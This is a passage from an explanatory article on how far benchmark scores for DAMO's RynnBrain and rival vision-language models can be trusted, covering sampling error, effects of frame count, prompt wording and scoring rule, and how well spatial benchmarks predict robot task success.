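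Changing the order of the answers can also expose shortcuts. In the strictest version, the model gets each question several times with the options in different positions and must choose correctly every time. The model trained only on MindCube fell from 51.7 to 23.1, while SenseNova-SI fell from 85.6 to 75.6. Anyone with RynnBrain's weights could run the same test.

### How much could be luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have written. With a different sample, the same model would score slightly higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. When a score is the share p of n questions answered correctly, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

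RynnBrain-8B got 46.8 per cent of ERQA's 400 questions right, with a standard error of √(0.468 × 0.532 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 46.0 per cent, with about the same standard error. If the two models' mistakes are independent, RynnBrain's 0.8-point lead has a standard error of 2.5 × √2 = 3.5 points.

The models' mistakes aren't actually independent, because both models answered the same questions and both will tend to fail on the hard ones. The comparison therefore depends on the questions that only one of them got right. RynnBrain's net lead is three questions, which can't be strong evidence that it is better, whatever the individual answers were. Even if the models had disagreed on only three questions and RynnBrain had been right on all of them, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in four. With more disagreements, a net lead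 of three would be even weaker evidence.

The table gives the lead that two equally good models would reach or exceed only about one time in 20, assuming independent mistakes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of RynnBrain-8B's score | Lead needed | Actual lead over Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RefSpatial-Bench | 200 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| ERQA | 400 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
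| MMSI-Bench | 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| QAEgo4D | 1,854 | 1.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 |

VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about only 288 videos, and a model that misjudges the scale of a room will probably get several questions about it wrong. The standard error is therefore probably larger than the 0.7 points or so expected from 5,000 independent questions. At the extreme, if a model got either all or none of the questions about each video right, the benchmark would in effect have 288 questions and a standard error of about 3 points. RynnBrain's 17.3-point lead over NVIDIA's model would still be far too large to be luck.

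Chance matters more when a company counts how many benchmark records its model has set. Across 20 benchmarks, two equally good models would on average show one difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### What a change of settings can do

Sampling error may not be the largest source of error in RynnBrain's scores, though it is the easiest to calculate. Cai and colleagues found on VSI-Bench that changing the number of video frames can move a score by several points and even reverse a ranking.

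| Frames per video | SenseNova-SI (InternVL3-8B) | Cambrian-S-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 | 64.6 | 58.6 |
| 32 | 68.7 | 63.6 |
| 64 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
| 128 | 66.3 | 67.5 |

SenseNova-SI leads Cambrian-S by 6 points with 16 frames and trails it by 1.2 with 128. SenseNova-SI was trained with at most 16 frames, while Cambrian-S was trained with 64 or 128. Neither ranking is wrong, but reporting only one would be misleading. A difference in the number of frames could also account for much of the 8-point gap between DAMO's and NVIDIA's VSI-Bench scores for RynnBrain-8B, though it's only one possible cause.

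The wording of a prompt can matter even more. In one EmbodiedBench test, a model controls a simulated robot arm and follows instructions such as stacking a prism on the cylinder to the right. The official prompt gives the model the positions of "object 1", "object 2" and so on. When Cai and colleagues tried a prompt with descriptive names, such as "first cylinder", InternVL3-8B's success rate doubled from 10.4 to 20.8 per cent. Training the model on eight million spatial examples and keeping the official prompt raised the rate only to 16.6 per cent.

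Google's tests of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 showed that asking a model to reason before it answers can help or hurt. Reasoning lowered scores when Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B on about 100,000 examples for judging directions. The version that answered directly scored 40.6, while three versions that wrote out their reasoning scored between 17.0 and 31.8. The researchers suspect that long written descriptions of a scene tend to contradict themselves.

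Mismatched coordinate formats probably explain some of the lowest scores in DAMO's and NVIDIA's tests. The scoring rule can also change the result, even when the program reads every point correctly. For ten pointing and grounding benchmarks, *PhysBrain 1.5* replaces the usual rules with an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that are correct with the share of the targets that they cover. Suppose a model is asked to point to all four mugs on a table and gives one point, which is on a mug. Under the usual rule it scores 1, because its only point is correct. Its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, because it covers only a quarter of the targets.

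Results from the same laboratory can vary too. DAMO itself tested Gemini 3 Pro on RoboSpatial for both reports, and the model scored 56.0 in February and 53.0 in July. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Cai and colleagues report 57.9 on VSI-Bench and 31.1 on MMSI-Bench, against 60.3 and 29.6 in DAMO's table. Differences of two or three points between laboratories are evidently normal, but they are too small to explain RynnBrain's gains of 10 points or more over its base model on these two benchmarks.

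### Do higher scores mean better robots?

DAMO's February grasping trials are too small to show a link. The table shows how many times each model picked up the correct object in ten trials of each task.

| Task | RynnBrain-VLA | Qwen3-VL version | π0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up bread | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Pick up a bowl | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed objects | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Total out of 30 | 23 | 18 | 14 |

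Two equally good systems would differ by five or more successes about one time in four. RynnBrain and the Qwen version both almost always reached for the right object. They differed afterwards, when the gripper had to close and lift. Dang and colleagues credit RynnBrain's advantage to its training in pointing, but pointing benchmarks don't measure closing and lifting, so their scores don't explain the advantage even if it is real.

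The July trials with RynnBrain 1.1 are stronger evidence that DAMO's training helps. More than half of the difference between the RynnBrain and Qwen versions came from one task, picking up spatulas with robotic hands, where RynnBrain succeeded 19 times out of 20 and Qwen 10. On the other two tasks combined, sprinkling petals and pouring wine, RynnBrain succeeded 33 times out of 40 and Qwen 26, a difference that could be due to chance.

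RynnBrain 1.1 also did better than two models built specifically to control robots. It completed 87 per cent of the trials, compared with 73 per cent for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and 65 per cent for π0.5. A single RynnBrain policy that DAMO trained on several tasks and robots together completed 92 per cent. That is only three more successes than with separate policies, but it suggests that combining the robots' data did no harm.

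These trials show whether RynnBrain is a better starting point than Qwen, but not which benchmarks predict success, because that requires comparing many models with different scores. Luo and colleagues tried such a comparison with RoboBench. They turned several open vision-language models into VLAs with as little extra training as possible, so that differences in performance would mostly reflect the original models, and ran them on two simulated tests, CALVIN and LIBERO-10.

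They measured the link with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For CALVIN, r was 0.884 with questions about objects and 0.833 with questions about scenes. LIBERO-10 was more closely related to choosing contact points and movement paths, with an r of 0.677. Diagnosing what went wrong in a failed movement was only weakly related to success in either test.

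The difference between the two simulators makes sense given their tasks. CALVIN has long tasks in changing scenes, so a robot has to keep track of its surroundings. LIBERO-10 uses a fixed table with many kinds of object, so choosing where to grip each one matters more. For a robot that closes the lid of a coffee maker, a score for finding handles may be more useful than an average over 20 benchmarks.

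These correlations still need caution, because a high correlation can arise by luck when only a few models are compared. With six models, for example, r would have to be above 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Luo and colleagues also compared several abilities with each simulator, which makes it more likely that some correlations are high by luck. Their scores come from RoboBench, not from the benchmarks in DAMO's tables.

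A model that scores higher on a spatial benchmark can do worse at robot tasks, as the EmbodiedBench results show. SenseNova-SI scores 68.8 on VSI-Bench, about twice GPT-4o's score in the original tests. But with the official EmbodiedBench prompt, GPT-4o completed 37.5 per cent of the simulated arm's tasks and SenseNova-SI completed 16.6 per cent. SenseNova-SI did do better than its own base model after spatial training, so the skill helps. But a robot also has to recognise the objects, understand the instruction and write its commands in the right form, and GPT-4o may have been better at those.

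### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check RynnBrain's scores, because DAMO released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with its code and RynnBrain-Bench. NVIDIA has already run RynnBrain-8B on 17 benchmarks. It confirmed some of the leads DAMO reported and found others to be smaller. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is harder to check because Google hasn't released its weights.

With open weights, researchers can test a model with other settings, without the images or with the answers in a different order. To find out what it would have scored without a particular training set, they would have to retrain it, and DAMO's statement about what it has released covers code, models and benchmarks, but not training data.

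A company choosing a model for its robots could avoid the problem of overlap by filming its own rooms and writing 200 new questions about them. Marking the answers by hand would also prevent formatting errors. With 200 questions, a 2-point lead would mean very little, but a 10-point lead would probably be real.
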